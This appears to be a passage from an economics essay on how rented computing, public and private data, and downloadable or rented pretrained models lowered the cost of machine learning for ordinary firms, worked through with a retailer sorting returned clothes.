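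A firm with modest aims probably never needed the cloud. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton took less than a week to train the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, using two gaming GPUs that sold for roughly $500 each. Any firm that could afford an engineer could also buy this hardware. Renting made more difference to firms that needed many GPUs for a short time, or that were launching a model without knowing how many customers would use it.

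### Why the training run itself became cheaper

The cost of a training run depends on two quantities besides the engineer's time:

cost of a run = calculations needed × price per calculation

Better chips lower the price per calculation, and better algorithms lower the number of calculations needed. Both would have helped even without rented computers.

*Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of calculations per second that a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years across all of them, and about every two years for the models popular in machine learning. Epoch AI has since estimated that this number grows by roughly 30% a year for machine-learning chips, which is close to the slower of the two rates.

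Algorithms improved faster than hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that by 2019 a network could be trained to match the accuracy of the 2012 winner of an image-recognition contest with 44 times fewer calculations. The number needed had halved every 16 months.

The two rates multiply. Over five years at those rates, the number of calculations falls by a factor of about 13 and the price of each by a factor of about 4, so a $10,000 training run would end up costing about $180. Actual bills sometimes fell even faster. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021*, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from about $1,100 in 2017 to less than $10 in 2020. That figure comes from a public contest in which experts tried to minimize the cost, so an ordinary engineer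 would have paid more.

More recent work suggests that small models have benefited less than these averages imply. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with individual improvements removed. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The cost of training a small model from scratch has therefore probably fallen much more slowly than the eight-month halving implies.

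Cheaper calculations do not always mean lower rents. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the rent for an H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, rose by 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026. Newer chips would normally have pushed its price down, but firms that could not get enough of them had turned to the H100. By mid-October the price in actual transactions was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November, the headline of The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* indicated a glut.

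These price swings affect a firm that rents, but a firm that bought an H100 in 2024 paid nothing more for it in September 2026. The renter, however, can switch to a better chip as soon as a provider offers one, while the owner has to keep using the old chip or sell it.

### What happened to firms that rented

If renting mainly makes experiments cheaper, its effects should be strongest among new firms. Ewens and colleagues looked for these effects in American venture capital, the money that specialist investors put into start-ups. Amazon's services were much more useful to some start-ups, such as social networks and online shops, than to others, so the study compares changes in funding after 2006 between the sectors that benefited most and the rest. This removes any trend common to both groups.

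Start-ups in the sectors that benefited raised 20% less in their first funding round than they otherwise would have, but those that survived for three years or more raised as much in total as such start-ups had before. This fits the rent-or-buy calculation, because the cloud let founders postpone the large purchase until they knew whether they needed it.

Investors used the savings to fund more start-ups. The number of first investments they made each year in these sectors nearly doubled, without a matching rise in later rounds, and they more often backed young, inexperienced founders. The start-ups failed more often, but when one did reach a second round, its value had risen nearly 20% more than that of comparable start-ups in other sectors.

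The weakness of this design is that other changes also affected internet companies around the time of Amazon's launch in 2006. Open-source software was spreading, and the iPhone arrived a year later. Either could have made it cheaper to start an online business or more attractive to invest in one. But general enthusiasm for the internet doesn't easily explain why only early funding fell, since enthusiasm should have raised it.

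Start-ups backed by venture capital are a small and unusual group. In *Economies Before Scale*, Jin and McElheran (2024) studied more ordinary businesses, using US Census Bureau records on about 26,600 factories a year from 2006 to 2014. They examined how each factory's sales related to its spending on outsourced information technology (IT) and to the IT equipment it owned, after accounting for its staff, materials, energy and other capital.

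Among factories no more than five years old, 1% more spending on outsourced IT was associated with 0.007% higher sales from the same inputs. Doubling the spending would therefore correspond to about half a percent more sales, which is small but not negligible for a business with thin margins. Older factories showed no such gain on average.

The results on survival fit the idea that buying equipment is risky for a new business. About 15% of young factories closed each year. Multiplying outsourced spending by about 2.7 (one unit on the study's logarithmic scale) was associated with a 4.9% lower risk of closing, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. The same proportional increase in owned equipment was associated with a 4.6% higher risk. For older factories, owning equipment protected better against closing than outsourcing did.

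Jin and McElheran also tested why young factories benefit. The gains were larger in industries with unpredictable demand, and in those industries even older factories benefited. New branches of established companies gained most when they entered an industry new to the parent. Factories likely to be short of money did not gain more than others. The main benefit therefore seems to be flexibility rather than a lower price.

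Their records do not separate the cloud from other outsourced IT, such as paying a contractor to run the company's servers. The timing suggests the cloud was responsible, because young factories gained nothing from outsourcing until after 2009, when cloud services suitable for established businesses became widely available. British data also suggest that the cloud helped young firms. In a study of the years 2008 to 2015 by Timothy DeStefano, Richard Kneller and Jonathan Timmis, summarised by ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute in Washington, employment in young firms that adopted the cloud grew 13% more a year than in similar firms whose broadband was not yet good enough to use it.

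Size may matter separately from age, because small firms have fewer specialists as well as less money. Caldarola and Fontanelli (2026), in *Scaling Up to the Cloud*, matched French surveys from 2016 and 2018 to company accounts and compared sales growth over five years. Cloud users grew about 15% more than non-users among firms at the 10th percentile of sales, and about 6% more among firms at the 90th.

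These are differences between firms that chose the cloud and firms that did not, and a fast-growing firm may buy cloud services because it is growing. To deal with this, Caldarola and Fontanelli used data on lightning strikes. Frequent strikes damage network equipment and slow the spread of good broadband, so firms in stormy districts use the cloud less for reasons that have little to do with their prospects. With this method, they confirmed that small firms benefit more. The estimated effects were also much larger than in the simple comparison, and Caldarola and Fontanelli advise caution about their size.

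The type of service the French firms rented matters more for machine learning. The extra benefit for small firms came entirely from rented software, such as accounting, office and customer-management programs. It appeared only among firms that already used another digital technology, such as online sales or big-data analysis. Renting infrastructure (storage and computing power) was associated with about 7% more growth on average, but small firms gained no more from it than large ones. Only 27% of the cloud users in 2018 rented computing power, while 89% rented storage.

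A firm that "uses the cloud" is usually storing files or doing its accounts there. The share of European companies using cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 41% in 2021, according to surveys cited by Niebel and Schomburg, but these figures do not measure the use of machine learning. In their own study of 19 industries in 17 European countries, cloud adoption was associated with lower spending on hardware, especially in services, but not with lower total spending on information and communication technology. It was associated with higher productivity only in manufacturing.

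These studies are good evidence that renting computing helps new businesses take risks they would otherwise avoid. A first machine-learning project is such a risk, though none of them measured whether a firm trained a model. The studies also suggest that rented infrastructure does little for a small firm without people who know how to use it.

### An expensive frontier and few suppliers

While the cost of reaching a fixed standard was falling, the cost of building the best models was rising steeply. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the most demanding training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold in five years. Developers at the frontier used cheaper computing to train much larger models, and they also increased their budgets.

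*The De-democratization of AI* (2020), by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, examined more than 170,000 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the 50 highest-ranked universities increased their share of AI research, and lower-ranked universities lost ground. To test whether deep learning was responsible, Ahmed and Wahed used the earlier history of these groups and of other research fields to estimate what would have happened without it. They attribute the gap to unequal access to computing power and call it a "compute divide", though large companies were also hiring away many of the leading researchers, which would have widened the gap too.

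This is a serious objection to any claim that the cloud made AI research equal. A university laboratory can rent the same chip as Google by the hour, but it can't pay for thousands of them for months, and the rent-or-buy calculation shows that renting is a bad deal for such long, heavy jobs. But publishing at a top conference is close to what the first section called matching the best, so the objection has little bearing on a retailer that wants to sort returns.

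The concern about suppliers also applies to small users. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a 21-month inquiry into cloud services. It found that Microsoft and AWS together took up to 70% of what British customers spent, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The inquiry group objected to technical and commercial barriers to switching provider, including the egress fees customers pay to move their own data out, and to the way Microsoft licenses its software to people who use a rival's cloud. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommends that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reports that both companies rejected the findings.

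The authority did not follow the recommendation in full. On 31 March 2026 it announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software but decided not to prioritise one into Microsoft's or AWS's cloud infrastructure. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls that choice a surprise. The authority instead accepted commitments from both companies on egress fees and on making their services work with others. Tech Policy Press points out that the commitments are not binding, and reports complaints from smaller providers that the largest ones have unfair access to senior officials who award public contracts.

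The more computing a firm rents, the more this concentration can cost it. If the retailer stores 100,000 photographs of 2 megabytes each, moving them to another provider costs $18 at 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price. If weak competition raised GPU prices by 20%, the retailer's $200 of experiments would cost $240. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing would pay up to $2 million a year more, and it would also have to rewrite much more software to leave its provider.

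A firm that wants a GPU for only a week doesn't have to rent it from Microsoft or AWS. In October 2026, EconoTimes collected advertised H100 prices from 34 providers. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that in 2025 the CMA thought AI still had limited influence on competition in the cloud, but expected that influence to grow because cloud providers and AI model developers are so closely linked.

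The main reply to the objection about the frontier is that most business tasks don't need the newest chips or the largest models, and the market for older chips supports this. 정 writes that customers use the four-year-old H100 to run models, train small and medium-sized ones and adapt existing ones. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older GPUs useful after newer ones appear. It estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar ability. Ornn sells data on GPU prices, so it benefits from an active market for old chips, but high rents for a 2022 chip are hard to explain if everyone needs the latest one.

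The reply is weaker when a firm depends on its supplier for more than the chip. An engineer can move a training script from one provider's GPU to another's in a day or two. Leaving is much harder for a firm that keeps its customer records, product catalogue and photographs in one provider's databases and runs its daily operations on them. Such a firm often spends less overall by renting GPUs from the provider that holds its data, even if another provider charges less by the hour.

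## Data: which data became available, and to whom

Data became plentiful in the 2010s, but a particular firm could still lack data suited to its task. A clothing retailer and a bank can use the same framework and rent the same type of GPU, but photographs of stained shirts are useful only to the retailer.

### Public datasets, web pages and company records

People who call data "available" may mean public research datasets, material collected from the web, or a company's own records.

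A public research dataset is a collection that someone has already gathered, cleaned and usually labelled. Varian's examples include Open Images, with about 9 million labelled pictures, and the Stanford Dogs dataset, with 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds. Such datasets are free to download, though some have licences that prohibit commercial use. Somebody else chose the labels, so they may not suit the user's purpose. For example, a model trained on the Stanford photographs can tell a beagle from a basset hound, but that does not help with sorting returned clothes.

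Web data consists of text and images that a program called a crawler copies from public sites. In the 2010s anyone with an engineer and enough storage could collect it. Each item costs very little, but the collection will include duplicates, spam and wrongly captioned pictures, and cleaning it costs money. Its legal status is uncertain. American copyright law protects articles and photographs, though not bare facts such as the entries in a telephone directory.

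Company records, such as sales, log-ins and returns, are a by-product of running a business. Only the company can use them unless it decides to share. Collecting them costs nothing extra, but the company does pay for the data pipeline that puts them in order. Labels can also be free if the business records what happened next. A bank, for instance, learns which payments were fraudulent when customers complain. Google had no speech recordings when it began work on voice recognition, so it launched a voice-operated telephone directory. A caller who asked for "Joe's Pizza" and then rang the number offered had in effect confirmed that the software recognised the name correctly. Varian says that Google trained its system on millions of such requests.

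The retailer gets labels without extra work only if its warehouse system stores each decision with the photograph. If the system stores only the photographs, someone has to go through them again to label them.

### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet, the best-known public dataset of the period, at Princeton University. She wanted pictures of nearly everything that English has a noun for. She took the categories from WordNet, a database that Princeton linguists had been building since 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges them from general to specific, for example from carnivore to dog to husky. According to Princeton Engineering, Li planned to find about a thousand pictures for each category.

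*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how software collected images for ImageNet. The software sent each category's name to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand results, so the software also tried longer phrases, such as "whippet dog", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Many of the results were wrong, and people had to check them. The first plan was to use undergraduates. Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, give the calculation that ruled it out. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each, three people checking every picture, and each person checking two pictures a second, the work would take

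40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds

or about 19 years for one person who never stopped. Li and Deng also rejected labelling by software, because the dataset could then be no better than the best software of the time.

The team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that matched, with several people voting on each one. Confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five votes, but confirming that it showed a cat of any kind took fewer. The team therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, and used the results to decide how much agreement to require for the rest. When a separate group checked 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

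About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls their work "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined.

By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. Li's group gave researchers free access for non-commercial research and education only. The yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Competitors trained their models on these pictures and sent in predictions for test pictures whose labels the organisers kept secret. The number of entries grew from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016, helped by the 2012 victory of AlexNet, the network trained on two gaming GPUs.

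### What Common Crawl and Kaggle added

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and lets anyone download the copies. According to Varian, by 2018 it had gathered petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) over eight years. Engineers no longer had to run a crawler, but they still had to filter out the junk. The unlabelled pages suited developers of language models best, since those models learn by predicting the next word. The group LAION later used Common Crawl to find billions of pictures with captions, and published a free list of them.

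Kaggle, which Google bought in 2017, runs contests on business problems in which a firm publishes some of its data and offers a prize for the best predictions. Varian, an early investor in Kaggle, lists several contests, including one in which the property site Zillow offered $1.2 million for better estimates of house prices and another that offered $25,000 for forecasts that would reduce unsold bakery goods. By 2017, when it took over the ImageNet contest, Kaggle had more than a million members and hosted 1,627 datasets. Students could practise on real business records, which they could seldom get elsewhere. A firm could get a model without hiring anyone, but only if it already had orderly records and was willing to let outsiders see them.

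### How much a larger dataset helps

As the training set grows, a model's error on new cases usually falls along a curve of this form, called a learning curve:

error = *a*·*n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *c* is the error that more data cannot remove. The retailer's model would have some of this error because experienced workers disagree about some garments and some tears are on the side that the camera misses. More data reduces the rest of the error, *a*·*n*^(−*b*), where *a* sets its size and *b* sets how quickly it falls.

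If *b* is 0.5, four times the data halves the reducible error:

*a*·(4*n*)^(−0.5) = ½ × *a*·*n*^(−0.5)

Suppose the retailer's model has an error floor of 4% and, after training on 5,000 photographs, a reducible error of 12%. Each label costs 24 cents in a warehouse worker's time.

| Labelled photographs | Cost of labels | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1,208 | 12% | 16% |
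| 20,000 | $4,833 | 6% | 10% |
| 80,000 | $19,333 | 3% | 7% |
| 320,000 | $77,333 | 1.5% | 5.5% |

Removing each percentage point of error costs about $600 when the retailer goes from 5,000 photographs to 20,000, but almost $39,000 when it goes from 80,000 to 320,000. The retailer would need more than three years of returns to have 320,000 photographs.

The value of 0.5 comes from theory. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that error in simple models typically falls as *n*^(−1/2) or *n*^(−1). Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the curve for deep networks by training them on larger and larger parts of several datasets. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/*b*) times the data, so a small difference in *b* greatly changes the amount of data needed.

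| Task | Measured *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right label among five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, single best guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

These figures are for networks from 2017, and the last row is an extrapolation far beyond any dataset Hestness and colleagues used. They also found that image networks trained from scratch did little better than guessing when they had fewer than about 25 pictures per category. If one returned garment in a thousand has a torn hem, 20,000 photographs of returned garments will include only about 20 torn hems.

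### Does more data beat better algorithms?

In 2009 the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that problems such as understanding language can't be reduced to neat formulas, and that learning from the large amounts of noisy, unlabelled data people produce anyway works better. Programmers often shorten this to "more data beats better algorithms".

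The learning curve can be used to compare the two. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered *a* but left *b* unchanged. A design that halves *a* therefore reduces error as much as multiplying the data by 2^(1/*b*), which is 4 when *b* is 0.5 and 225 when it is 0.128. So a better algorithm saves the most data where error falls slowly. The slogan could still hold in language, the field it came from, because text was so abundant that researchers could keep multiplying *n* for years, while nobody knew how to keep halving *a*.

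Another Google team, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, tried the same approach with pictures in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They used 300 million images, about 250 times as many as the ImageNet contest. Software had labelled the images from signals on the web, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The team trained a network on these images for two months with 50 GPUs, then trained it further on the contest's pictures. It reached 79.2% accuracy on the contest's task, compared with 77.5% for a network trained only on the contest's pictures. In tests on locating objects, each tenfold increase in the number of training images improved performance by about the same amount.

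Sun and colleagues concluded that researchers had undervalued data, but 1.7 percentage points is a small gain from 250 times as many images. The gain was small partly because the extra images were labeled with other categories, so they helped much less than the same number of new contest images would have.

Varian disagrees, pointing out that the contest's error rate kept falling although its training set stayed about the same size. The best entry got 28% wrong in 2010 and 3% in 2016, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses. At the slope in the table, achieving that with data alone would have required almost 100 times as many pictures. Algorithms, hardware and expertise must have made the difference. Varian's employer had more data than almost anyone and some reason to play down the advantage, but the contest results are public. They don't show that data was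 unimportant, though, because competitors needed 1.2 million labelled pictures before deep networks could outperform the older methods.

Evidence from retailing suggests that the kind of data matters as much as the quantity. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) cites a study of Amazon's sales forecasts by Patrick Bajari and colleagues. Forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on that product, but having more products in the same category hardly helped. An ordinary firm therefore benefits from more data mainly when the data relate to its own task.

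### Why firms keep data to themselves

Any number of firms can train on the same million labelled pictures at once. Economists call such goods non-rival. Jones and Tonetti argue that society therefore gains when many firms use the same data, and give the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have 1,000 labelled images, which cost almost nothing to copy. If they pool them, every hospital can train on 100,000, and with a *b* of 0.5 the reducible error falls to a tenth of what it was.

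A hospital that sells its images gets only a small part of that benefit and may help a competitor overtake it. Jones and Tonetti therefore expect firms to hoard data, even when sharing would be better overall. Firms can also keep data secret more easily than ideas. An engineer who changes jobs keeps their knowledge of machine learning but can't memorise a million driving records, and the company can encrypt those records. The argument is theoretical, and the estimated loss from hoarding depends on the numbers put into the model.

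Even a willing seller may struggle to find a buyer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, point out that buyers can't judge a dataset without examining it, and once they have examined it, they can copy it.

Google never released its 300 million images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a larger private Google collection of nearly 3 billion images, about 200 times the size of the full ImageNet. Public image data had grown greatly since 2008, but companies that ran search engines and social networks still owned the largest collections.

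New companies relied on private data too. In *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (2021), Bessen, Impink and colleagues surveyed AI start-ups and found that 56% used their own proprietary data and 79% used data from their customers. Start-ups with their own data went on to raise more venture capital between January 2019 and May 2020 than similar start-ups without it. This difference appeared only among start-ups that said owning data was a major advantage in their market.

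This result is based on 150 companies, and only 13% of those invited answered the survey. Bessen and colleagues allowed for earlier funding, age and location, but they accept that well-funded start-ups may find it easier to get data. They doubt that rules requiring companies to share data would help start-ups much, since investors seem to pay for data that competitors can't get.

Many start-ups get their data from their customers. *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024) reports that 83% trained models on customers' data and that about half kept the right to reuse it. If a retailer hired such a company to sort its returns, the company might use the retailer's photographs to train a model for a rival shop. The retailer might also get a better model because the company had trained on the rival's photographs.

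### Web data becomes harder to use

For most of the 2010s, few website owners objected to crawlers, which brought them visitors from search engines. Chatbots, however, could answer a question without sending the reader to the site, so many publishers told AI companies' crawlers to stay out. They did this with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some sites also require a log-in. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that owners can now effectively exclude others from data that, in principle, everyone could share.

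Some owners sell access instead. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected 24 major deals made between 2020 and 2025:

- Google pays about $60 million a year for posts on the discussion site Reddit.
- OpenAI agreed in May 2024 to pay the publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for its own services. That agreement still has more than two years to run.
- The publisher HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author.
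- The picture agency Freepik licensed about 200 million images at 2 to 4 cents each.

Only 7 of the 24 deals pay the people who created the material. Reddit's users, for example, get nothing.

Lawsuits have also made it more expensive to take material without permission. Authors sued Anthropic over books it had used for training. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Anthropic agreed that September to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

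A company training a large model in 2026 therefore has to budget for licences and lawyers as well as a crawler. The largest developers can afford this more easily than a newcomer. The retailer doesn't crawl the web, so it pays these costs only through its suppliers' prices.

Developers can partly make up for missing data with synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a computer. This worked extremely well for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won, so every generated game came with a correct label. No such rule can determine whether a returned coat is fit for sale. The retailer's engineer could turn one photograph of a torn hem into ten by shifting, rotating and resizing it, but the training data would still show only one tear. An image generator could add stains to pictures of clean shirts, though real stains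 might look different. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas likewise think synthetic data can replace some real data but not enough of the unusual cases.

### Was data ever cheap for the retailer?

At Freepik's prices, 20,000 stock photographs would cost the retailer between $400 and $800. They would show clean clothes in good light, so they would be nearly useless for sorting returns. The retailer's own photographs cost nothing extra, because the warehouse takes them anyway. Labelling 20,000 of them would cost about $4,800, or $14,500 if three people judge each one, as in Li's plan for ImageNet. Unlike Li, the retailer can't easily give the job to strangers, because they don't know its standards for resale.

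Like the computing bill, these labelling costs are small beside the cost of engineering, and they would not have prevented the retailer from using machine learning. The time needed to collect photographs could have. A warehouse that took no photographs before 2018 had none to label that year, and a shop with 2,000 returns a year would need ten years to collect 20,000. Rare faults such as torn hems are a problem for both, because they can only get more photographs by waiting for the faults to recur.

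In the 2010s, firms such as online shops and banks could get data cheaply because their ordinary business recorded both cases and outcomes, such as loans and whether they were repaid. Other firms had free access to millions of pictures of dogs, cars and furniture. These were of little direct use to them, but were more useful for training a model before teaching it a firm's own task. A model that has already learned from those pictures needs far fewer examples to recognize something new, such as torn hems in clothing.

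## Ready-made models: reusing or renting what others have trained

A network trained on pictures of dogs and furniture can help find torn hems because much of what it has learned applies to any photograph. The trained network is a file of parameters. A small one has about 11 million and takes up about 45 megabytes. To produce that file, somebody had to install the software, run GPUs for days and obtain the 1.2 million labelled pictures of the ImageNet contest. At the retailer's cost of 24 cents a label, the labels alone would cost about $290,000. Anyone who downloads the file gets the results of that work and needs only enough software and computing power to run it.

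### Transfer learning, step by step

Transfer learning means reusing most of a model trained for one task to do another. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) explains why this works for images. Networks trained on different pictures tend to develop similar first layers, which respond to edges and blobs of colour. The last layer depends on the task because it scores each category. An engineer can therefore keep the early layers and replace the last one.

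Suppose the retailer's engineer starts with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on the contest's 1,000 categories, and wants it to sort returns into three piles.

1. The engineer downloads the network and freezes its parameters, so that training cannot change them.
2. The engineer replaces the last layer, which gives 1,000 scores, with a new one that gives three. The new layer's parameters start at random values.
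3. A short program resizes the photographs and adjusts their colour values exactly as the network's makers did with theirs.
4. The framework trains the new layer on a few hundred labelled photographs, for example 200 from each pile.
5. If the results are not good enough, the engineer unfreezes some of the older layers and trains those too. This is called fine-tuning.
6. The engineer tests the model on photographs that played no part in the training.

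The Keras library's guide *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* recommends changing the parameters only very slightly at each step of fine-tuning. Larger changes to fit a few hundred pictures could overwrite what the network learned from a million.

The training in step 4 is a small job. The frozen layers turn each photograph into 512 numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₅₁₂, and the new layer calculates a score for each pile:

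score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*h*₅₁₂ + *b*

The model picks the pile with the highest score. Each pile has 512 weights and one *b*, so three piles need 3 × 513 = 1,539 parameters. KodeKloud, which sells training courses, trained just 1,539 of a network's 11,178,051 parameters on 30 pictures. The model then chose correctly among three options 97.78% of the time. The same network trained from random values was right 33.33% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

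François Chollet made a larger comparison in a 2016 tutorial on telling cats from dogs, which the site bot-vault summarises. A network trained from scratch on 2,000 pictures reached 80% accuracy. Reusing a frozen pretrained network raised this to 90%, and fine-tuning its upper layers raised it to 94%. If error fell with added data at the rate Hestness and colleagues measured on ImageNet, counting only a network's single best guess, cutting it from 20% to 6% with data alone would take about 50 times as many pictures. But the ImageNet contest's categories included cats and many breeds of dog, so the pretrained network had already learned from similar pictures, an advantage it wouldn't have with stains.

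For the retailer, suppose more cautiously that adapting a downloaded network with 600 photographs works as well as training one from scratch with 20,000. Suppose also that adapting takes one hour and training from scratch takes 50, on a GPU that rents for 97 cents an hour.

| | Adapt a downloaded network | Train from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 600 | 20,000 |
| Cost of labels | $145 | $4,833 |
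| Cost of computing | $1 | $49 |
| Time for a shop with 2,000 returns a year to collect the photographs | under 4 months | 10 years |

The retailer saves about $4,700, which is little compared with the cost of engineering. Transfer learning helps the small shop far more, because it no longer has to wait ten years for data.

Reusing a trained model also helps with rare faults. The retailer's 20,000 photographs include only about 20 torn hems, too few to train a network from scratch, but KodeKloud's demonstration used about ten pictures per category. Twenty examples may therefore be enough to train the model, but they are too few to test whether it works. If the engineer keeps back ten torn hems and the model recognises nine, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

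The engineer can also make mistakes that the software does not report. KodeKloud warns that if the colour adjustment in step 3 is wrong, accuracy drops without any error message.

### Downloading a model

Researchers were sharing trained networks by 2014, when Caffe's developers at Berkeley set up a web page of them called the Model Zoo. Posit's *Training a convnet with a small dataset* (2017) describes many image models, usually trained on ImageNet, as available to download. Chilamkurthy's *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* shows beginners how to adapt such a model in PyTorch to tell ants from bees, using about 120 training pictures of each.

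Hugging Face now runs the best-known collection, a website where anyone can publish a model with a description and a licence. It passed a million models in 2024. With the company's Transformers library, a user can download and run a model in a few lines of Python.

An adapted ResNet-18 runs on an ordinary office computer, but a large language model does not. The largest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a firm would need 13 of them just to load the model. At the hourly price of $2.73 per H100 that Mills found in October 2026, renting them would cost about $311,000 a year, even if nobody used the model.

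Smaller models are a cheaper alternative. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the best models' performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). A firm can also pay another company per request to run a large open-weight model. Any company with enough GPUs can offer the same model, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues expect competition to keep its price close to the cost of running it (*The Price of Progress*, 2025).

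### Paying per request

In 2015 and 2016 Microsoft, Google and Amazon began selling prediction services for images and speech. A customer's program sent a photograph over the internet and got back labels, or sent a recording and got back text. The customer needed a programmer but no knowledge of machine learning. These services were cheap, but customers had to accept the supplier's labels.

General language models removed that restriction, because customers can describe the labels they want. OpenAI began offering access to one, GPT-3, in June 2020. Newer models also accept pictures. Suppliers charge for the tokens a customer sends and, at a higher rate, for the tokens the model produces.

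Suppose each of the retailer's photographs, with the instructions, takes 1,500 tokens and each answer takes 100. Processing 100,000 returns a year would then use 150 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026) gives October prices for the first two models below. The third is the frontier model Anthropic released in November.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of a year's returns |
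|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,600 |

Having a person judge the same returns costs about $24,000. The retailer therefore saves money with Opus 5.5 if all other costs, including connecting the service, checking its answers and correcting its mistakes, are less than about $23,000 a year. Engineering the bare-bones system cost $159,000 a year, so a task much too small to justify building a model can be large enough to justify renting one.

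### Instructions instead of training

A model's answer depends on its input and its parameters, which we can write as

answer = *f*(input; θ)

Whereas transfer learning adapts the model by changing some of θ, an instruction changes only the input. This works because the supplier has already trained the model to continue a wide variety of text and then to follow instructions. Its training text included many descriptions of stains, tears and polka dots, so the retailer only has to say which of them matter.

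In 2018 the retailer could express its standards only through thousands of past decisions, whereas in 2026 an employee can write that a garment needs cleaning if it has a mark larger than a fingernail that isn't part of the pattern. If the retailer later decides to accept small marks on dark clothes, the employee changes a sentence, and nobody has to relabel old photographs. The employee can also put a few labelled examples in the request, and the model can use them without any change to its parameters.

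A general model works badly when the necessary information is only in a firm's own records. For example, it has no data on which of a retailer's customers tend to return their purchases. The retailer could paste a few hundred past orders into a request, but a decision tree fitted to all its orders would probably predict returns better and cost almost nothing to run.

Renting a large model is also a poor choice when a firm needs a huge number of quick decisions. If a bank used GPT-5.6 Luna to check a billion payments a year, at 1,500 input tokens each, the input alone would cost $300,000. A small model trained on the bank's own payments can run on one of the bank's machines and answer within milliseconds.

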